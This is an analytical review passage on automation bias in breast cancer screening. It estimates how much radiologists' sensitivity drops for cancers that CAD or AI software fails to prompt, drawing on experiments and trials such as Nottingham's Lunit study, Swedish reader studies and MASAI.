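The loss need not triple, but there is good reason to expect it to grow. In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, CAD prompted 80% of cancers and 40% of similar harmless shadows, so a missing prompt cut the odds of cancer to a third of their previous value. If the software prompts 95% of cancers and the same 40% of harmless shadows, a missing prompt cuts the odds to a twelfth. A reader who reasons correctly will therefore give more weight to a missing prompt from better software, and will dismiss a larger share of the cancers it misses.

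Taplin's radiologists recalled only 37.4% of the unprompted cancers unaided, so a 22-point loss would have meant missing almost 60% of the cancers they had recalled. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers that either AI or human readers had missed. The median size was 9 millimetres for those AI missed and 21 millimetres for those people missed. If AI often misses small cancers that people can find, deferring to it may cause a larger loss.

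A 5% miss rate is also optimistic for some settings. In an Australian screening round, the commercial AI product Transpara gave its highest risk score to 63 of 67 cancers, so it missed 6% (*Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*). In a Japanese test, *Evaluation of the Applicability of an Overseas-Trained Artificial Intelligence System*, AI detected 100 of 127 cancers and missed 21%, although the team classed ten of the 127 as not visible. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Transpara correctly classifies most cancers found by screening but only about half of interval cancers. If AI misses 21% of cancers, a 22-point loss in readers' sensitivity for those cancers lowers overall sensitivity by 4.6 points, compared with 1.1 points if AI misses 5%.

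### False prompts, scores and timing

First-generation CAD placed about two false prompts on each examination, so most of the cancers it missed were on mammograms with prompts elsewhere. AI can produce far fewer false prompts. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) tested a system in Sweden that flagged only 15 of 379 healthy women.

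Fewer false prompts could make the loss smaller or larger. They distract readers less, and Poller's radiologist found more of the uncued lesions when there were fewer false cues. But when a system gives few false prompts, more of the cancers it misses will be on mammograms with no prompts at all, where the City University team found its largest loss. For such a system, the team's figure for cancers on those mammograms is a better guide than its average for all unprompted cancers.

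How often a system flags examinations depends partly on its threshold. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* pooled results for Transpara at several thresholds. As the threshold rose from 3 to 9, false positives fell from 72% to 11%, while false negatives rose from 0.02% to 0.12%. The false-negative rates look small because they seem to be shares of all examinations, most of which contain no cancer, but the increase still means six times as many missed cancers. A loss measured at one threshold may not hold at another, even for the same product.

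Many AI products also score each finding or the whole examination. A cancer that AI misses may therefore come with an explicit low score, whereas CAD users had to infer reassurance from a missing mark. This should lead readers to find fewer of the missed cancers. In some cases, though, scores could help readers find more. If AI marks a tumour but scores it only 12 out of 100, the reader at least looks at the spot. CAD would not have marked the tumour if it fell below the threshold.

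Radiologists were instructed to read the mammograms before looking at CAD's prompts. AI often shows its output from the start, so readers may never form their own opinion. That should increase the loss, and Kunar's volunteers did miss more cancers when the cues appeared immediately. In ScreenTrustCAD, a study described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, radiologists did not see the AI results, and AI could only add examinations to the list for the consensus meeting. Readers cannot be reassured by output they never see, so the loss should be close to zero unless they relax because they know that AI is checking too.

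### Trust, and one reader or two

Readers have reason to trust AI more than they trusted CAD, and more trust should increase both the omission loss and the prompting gain. In a Dutch-led experiment with 12 radiologists, AI alone did better than the radiologists did with its help. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* quotes an editorial by Jeremy Wolfe, who had worked on the letter-search experiments with CAD. He wrote that the readers "could have had more faith in this AI in this situation".

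Readers can also trust AI less than expected. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed first readings by either AI or a colleague. They were about twice as likely to correct a given kind of error if AI had made it. This was mainly because they rejected AI's false positives, so it is not evidence that they looked harder for cancers AI had missed. When the first reader, whether AI or a colleague, had missed a cancer, the radiologists found it in only 20 of 52 readings.

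Trust also changes with use. Paola Clauser warned in an editorial that radiologists used to an AI performing well may not notice when an update to the AI or the mammography machine makes the AI perform worse (quoted in Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*).

Double reading reduces the loss only if one of the readers does not see the AI output. Suppose that a single reader finds 50% of AI-missed cancers unaided and 40% with AI. If two readers' misses are independent and a cancer counts as found when either reader recalls the patient, the results are as follows.

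| Who reads the mammogram | AI-missed cancers found |
|---|---|
| Two readers, both unaided | 75% |
| Two readers, one with AI | 70% |
| Two readers, both with AI | 64% |
| One reader, unaided | 50% |
| One reader with AI | 40% |

When both readers use AI, the pair loses 11 points, slightly more than a single reader loses. If one reader with AI replaces two without it, the loss is 35 points, and 25 of those points come from removing the second reader. A programme that makes this change cannot predict the total effect on AI-missed cancers from an omission loss in single readers.

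### Ten NHS readers and 14 missed cancers

The AI experiment most like the old CAD experiments comes from a team at the University of Nottingham. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten NHS screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience judged 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with software from the company Lunit. Of the 60 mammograms, 14 showed cancers that the AI had missed and 26 showed cancers that it had prompted correctly. The other 20 were from healthy women, 14 with false prompts and six with none.

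On the 14 cancers that AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% (10 cancers) unaided and 39% (5.5 cancers) with AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives the p-value as 0.002. The team used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares each reader's two scores. With ten readers, 0.002 is the lowest p-value the exact version of this test can produce, and it occurs only if all ten did worse with AI.

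The fall was remarkably consistent among readers, but it was measured on only 14 cancers. If the effect varies between cancers with a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the earlier examples, that variation alone adds a margin of error of about 10 points in either direction. The limited number of readers adds more uncertainty.

A bigger concern is that everyone read without AI first, and there are signs of a general change in their reading between the sessions. For the 14 healthy women with false prompts, specificity rose from 21% to 39%, although we would expect false prompts to lower it. In the threshold model, a shift of this size (0.53 standard deviations) would lower sensitivity on the missed cancers from 71% to about 51%, leaving only 12 points of the 32-point drop unexplained. A general shift would also have lowered recall of the 26 correctly prompted cancers, so that result is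 worth checking before relying on the 32-point drop.

AI may itself have caused the shift, because it scored each prompt and showed prompts with scores as low as 10 out of 100. AuntMinnie describes one healthy woman whose mammogram had three prompts, scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall without AI, but only two did with it. The readers may well have taken the low scores as evidence that the spots were harmless. If so, these prompts count as false positives in the experiment even though they reassured the readers, and the 20 points due to the shift are part of AI's effect.

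Eye tracking showed that when AI missed a cancer, readers using it made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second, compared with 0.47 without it. Taib and colleagues, quoted by Hall, attribute the missed cancers to this reduced search effort. But the fixation rate fell by only about 6%, while the median reader missed nearly half of the cancers found without AI. Readers probably also saw some of the tumours and dismissed them.

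The team found changes in visual search only when AI was wrong. This is puzzling, because a reader who sees no prompt does not know whether AI has missed a cancer or the mammogram is healthy. If the lack of a prompt reduces searching, it should also do so on healthy mammograms. The set included only six of those, so the team had little chance of detecting a reduction there.

### Three Swedish radiologists and 379 cancers

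Al-Bazzaz and colleagues studied far more cancers but used only three readers. They chose screening mammograms from 379 women who had a cancer diagnosed within two years and from 379 healthy women. Two radiologists read each examination, and if either flagged it, two of the three then decided together whether to recall the woman. The radiologists did this first without AI and, six weeks later, with Lunit's software, which displayed an overall score and marked any finding that scored at least 10. The researchers counted an examination as positive if AI scored it at 40 or more.

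With AI, the radiologists' sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% and their specificity rose from 67% to 86%. They missed 39 cancers they had found without AI and found 16 they had missed. The net loss of 23 cancers lowered sensitivity by 6 percentage points (approximate 95% confidence interval 2 to 10). This interval allows for variation among cancers but not among readers.

These figures cover all the cancers, but they still limit how large the omission loss could have been. AI scored 118 of the 379 cancers below 40. If AI did not reduce recall of the other 261, the whole net loss must have come from those 118, which is 23 out of 118, or about 19 points. The loss cannot have exceeded 39 out of 118, or 33 points. Some of the 118 still carried a low-scoring prompt, so not all of them were unprompted in the older sense.

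The list probably exaggerated the loss. It contained so many cancers that the radiologists recalled women far more readily than in screening, where the original readers had a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 98% on the same women. AI had been set to match ordinary screening, and it moved the radiologists back towards that standard. Some of the cancers they stopped recalling were probably borderline cases that a reader in daily screening would not have recalled either. They changed their minds most often about subtle signs such as architectural distortion and less often about calcifications.

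The table compares both experiments with the CAD-era estimates. Its last column gives the loss as a share of the cancers readers found unaided, because the sets differed greatly in difficulty.

| Experiment | Missed cancers | Recalled unaided | Recalled with software | Loss in points | Share of unaided finds lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK trial, CAD | 15 | 42.9% | 40.6% | 2.3 | 5% |
| Taplin, Rutter and Lehman, CAD | probably 49 at most | 37.4% | 30.1% | 7.3 | 20% |
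| City University, CAD, different readers | 20 | 57% | 39% | 18 | 32% |
| Taib and colleagues, AI | 14 | 71% | 39% | 32 | 45% |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, AI, double reading | 118 | not separated | not separated | 19 to 33 (calculated) | not separated |

Both AI losses are larger than the CAD losses, but neither can be compared cleanly with them, because the City University figure is not corrected for differences between its two groups and both AI teams always held the unaided session first. On unmarked cancers alone, the City University readers with CAD found 54% fewer than the unaided readers, so the Nottingham result is within the range of the older results.

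### A wrong category and a missing prompt

The most dramatic numbers about AI and mammography come from a different kind of experiment. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each one. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

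| Radiologists' experience | Correct category when AI was right | Correct category when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Both columns come from readings with the supposed AI, and nobody read the same mammograms unaided, so these falls of 37 to 60 points are not omission losses. If the inexperienced radiologists would have got 50% right on their own, correct suggestions raised their score by about 30 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 30, but the experiment gives no way to check that split.

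A wrong category also differs from a missing prompt because it gives the reader a specific answer to copy, whereas she must decide for herself what, if anything, a missing prompt means. The category can be too high as well as too low, and one that is too high leads to a needless recall rather than a missed cancer. The inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high. A radiologist can also get the category wrong and still make the right decision about recall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, adds that the figures do not transfer directly to practice because the system was simulated.

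In later work with smaller errors, Filippo Pesapane and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 examinations, half of them cancers, and shifted 30% of the categories assigned by the AI by one step. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the radiologists followed the wrong advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before deciding. When they saw it after an initial reading, they wrongly revised their decision in 33.9% of cases.

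That second figure is surprisingly high, given that readers in the 2014 CAD experiment kept their recorded ratings about 98% of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Pesapane's covers only cases with wrong advice, but they suggest that reading first protects readers less when the software gives a verdict than when it only marks spots. Heatmaps showing which areas had influenced the AI roughly halved both rates, but the heatmap session always came last, so practice may have contributed.

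A wrong score can also change a woman's management without changing how the reader describes the image. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents saw risk estimates, some of them wrong. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the right BI-RADS category despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the woman's management to follow the estimate. Researchers who record only the category would miss this effect, so a test of omission loss should record the recall decision.

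### Better totals and hidden losses

Two recent experiments had results much more favourable to AI. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025), the study on which Wolfe commented, 12 radiologists read mammograms from 75 cancer cases and 75 healthy women. With AI, their AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Their sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2%, which was not quite significant (p = 0.06), and specificity hardly changed. *AI-supported approaches for mammography single and double reading* (Brancato, Magni and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger gain among 26 radiologists, whose mean sensitivity on 30 cancers rose from 69.2% to 84.5%.

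First-generation CAD had no comparable success in the large experiments that compared separate readings with and without it. But neither AI result shows how well readers found the cancers that AI missed. If AI missed 5% of the cancers in Gommers's set, or about four, a 32-point drop in readers' sensitivity for those cancers would lower overall sensitivity by only 1.6 points. A modest gain on the other 71 would offset that.

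The eye tracking in that experiment suggests how both effects could arise. With AI, radiologists looked directly at 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, but spent 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4 on the lesion area. This focus is useful when AI has marked the lesion, but it could lead radiologists to miss a lesion elsewhere. AuntMinnie reports that Gommers's team is now testing whether radiologists should see the AI output immediately or only on request.

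Brancato and colleagues also simulated using AI as an independent second reader, so that a flag from either the radiologist or AI counted. Sensitivity reached 91.8%, compared with 84.5% when radiologists saw the AI output and made the decision. Some of that 7-point gap must come from correct prompts that radiologists dismissed, and some could come from cancers they would have found alone but dismissed when AI marked nothing. Combining the two readings by rule avoids the second problem but also lowers specificity, which was 83.0% in the simulation, compared with 90.8% for a single radiologist with AI support.

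The largest trial with complete results, MASAI in Sweden, randomised more than 105,000 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported screening, in which AI sent most examinations to one reader and high-risk ones to two, and also marked suspicious findings. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports 29% more cancers detected and 44% less reading. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, showed sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, with equal specificity and no significant difference in interval cancers, according to Ya Libnan's *AI helped doctors find 29% more breast cancers* (2026). This is strong evidence that AI-supported screening as a whole finds more cancers, but readers using it could easily still find fewer of the cancers that AI misses. Screening detected 338 cancers in the AI group, which at 80.5% sensitivity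 implies about 420 in all. If AI missed 5% of those, and the share of them that readers found fell by 32 percentage points, about seven detections would be lost, yet the AI group had 76 more detections than the control group. The UK has begun a trial with nearly 700,000 women to test whether most mammograms need only one specialist if AI assists, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. Its overall results will likewise combine the effects of adding AI and removing a reader.

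### Does the human tendency outweigh the change of tool?

The argument for expecting similar losses with AI is that readers have not changed. They still search for rare cancers under time pressure, and a missing prompt is still evidence that a spot is harmless. In every experiment that gave separate figures for cancers the software missed, readers recalled fewer of them with the software than without it, whether it was CAD or AI. Years of experience did not protect readers in the Nottingham experiment from this loss. Pesapane argues in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that the conditions for repeating the history of CAD are in place, since hospitals can again adopt products faster than they learn how people read with them.

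The case against applying the old results is that the tools and how they are used have changed in ways that affect the size of the loss. AI can miss a smaller share of cancers, score what it finds, and be used to decide how many people read a mammogram. It has also improved overall results in experiments and in a large randomised trial. Multiplying the old loss by the old miss rate would therefore give the wrong answer for most current products, and that answer could be too high or too low.

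The size of the effect varied widely between the CAD experiments, which weakens the case for applying either figure to deep-learning AI. The average loss was 2.3 points in the UK trial and 18 in the City University experiment, although both used ImageChecker and shared many readers. The size is even less certain with a different product, so it is safer to predict the direction of the effect than its size.

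Measuring how well readers find the cancers that a new product misses will be harder than it was for CAD, because good software misses few cancers. If AI misses 5% of cancers, researchers need about 2,000 women with cancer to get 100 that it missed. At five cancers per 1,000 screens, finding those women would take about 400,000 mammograms.
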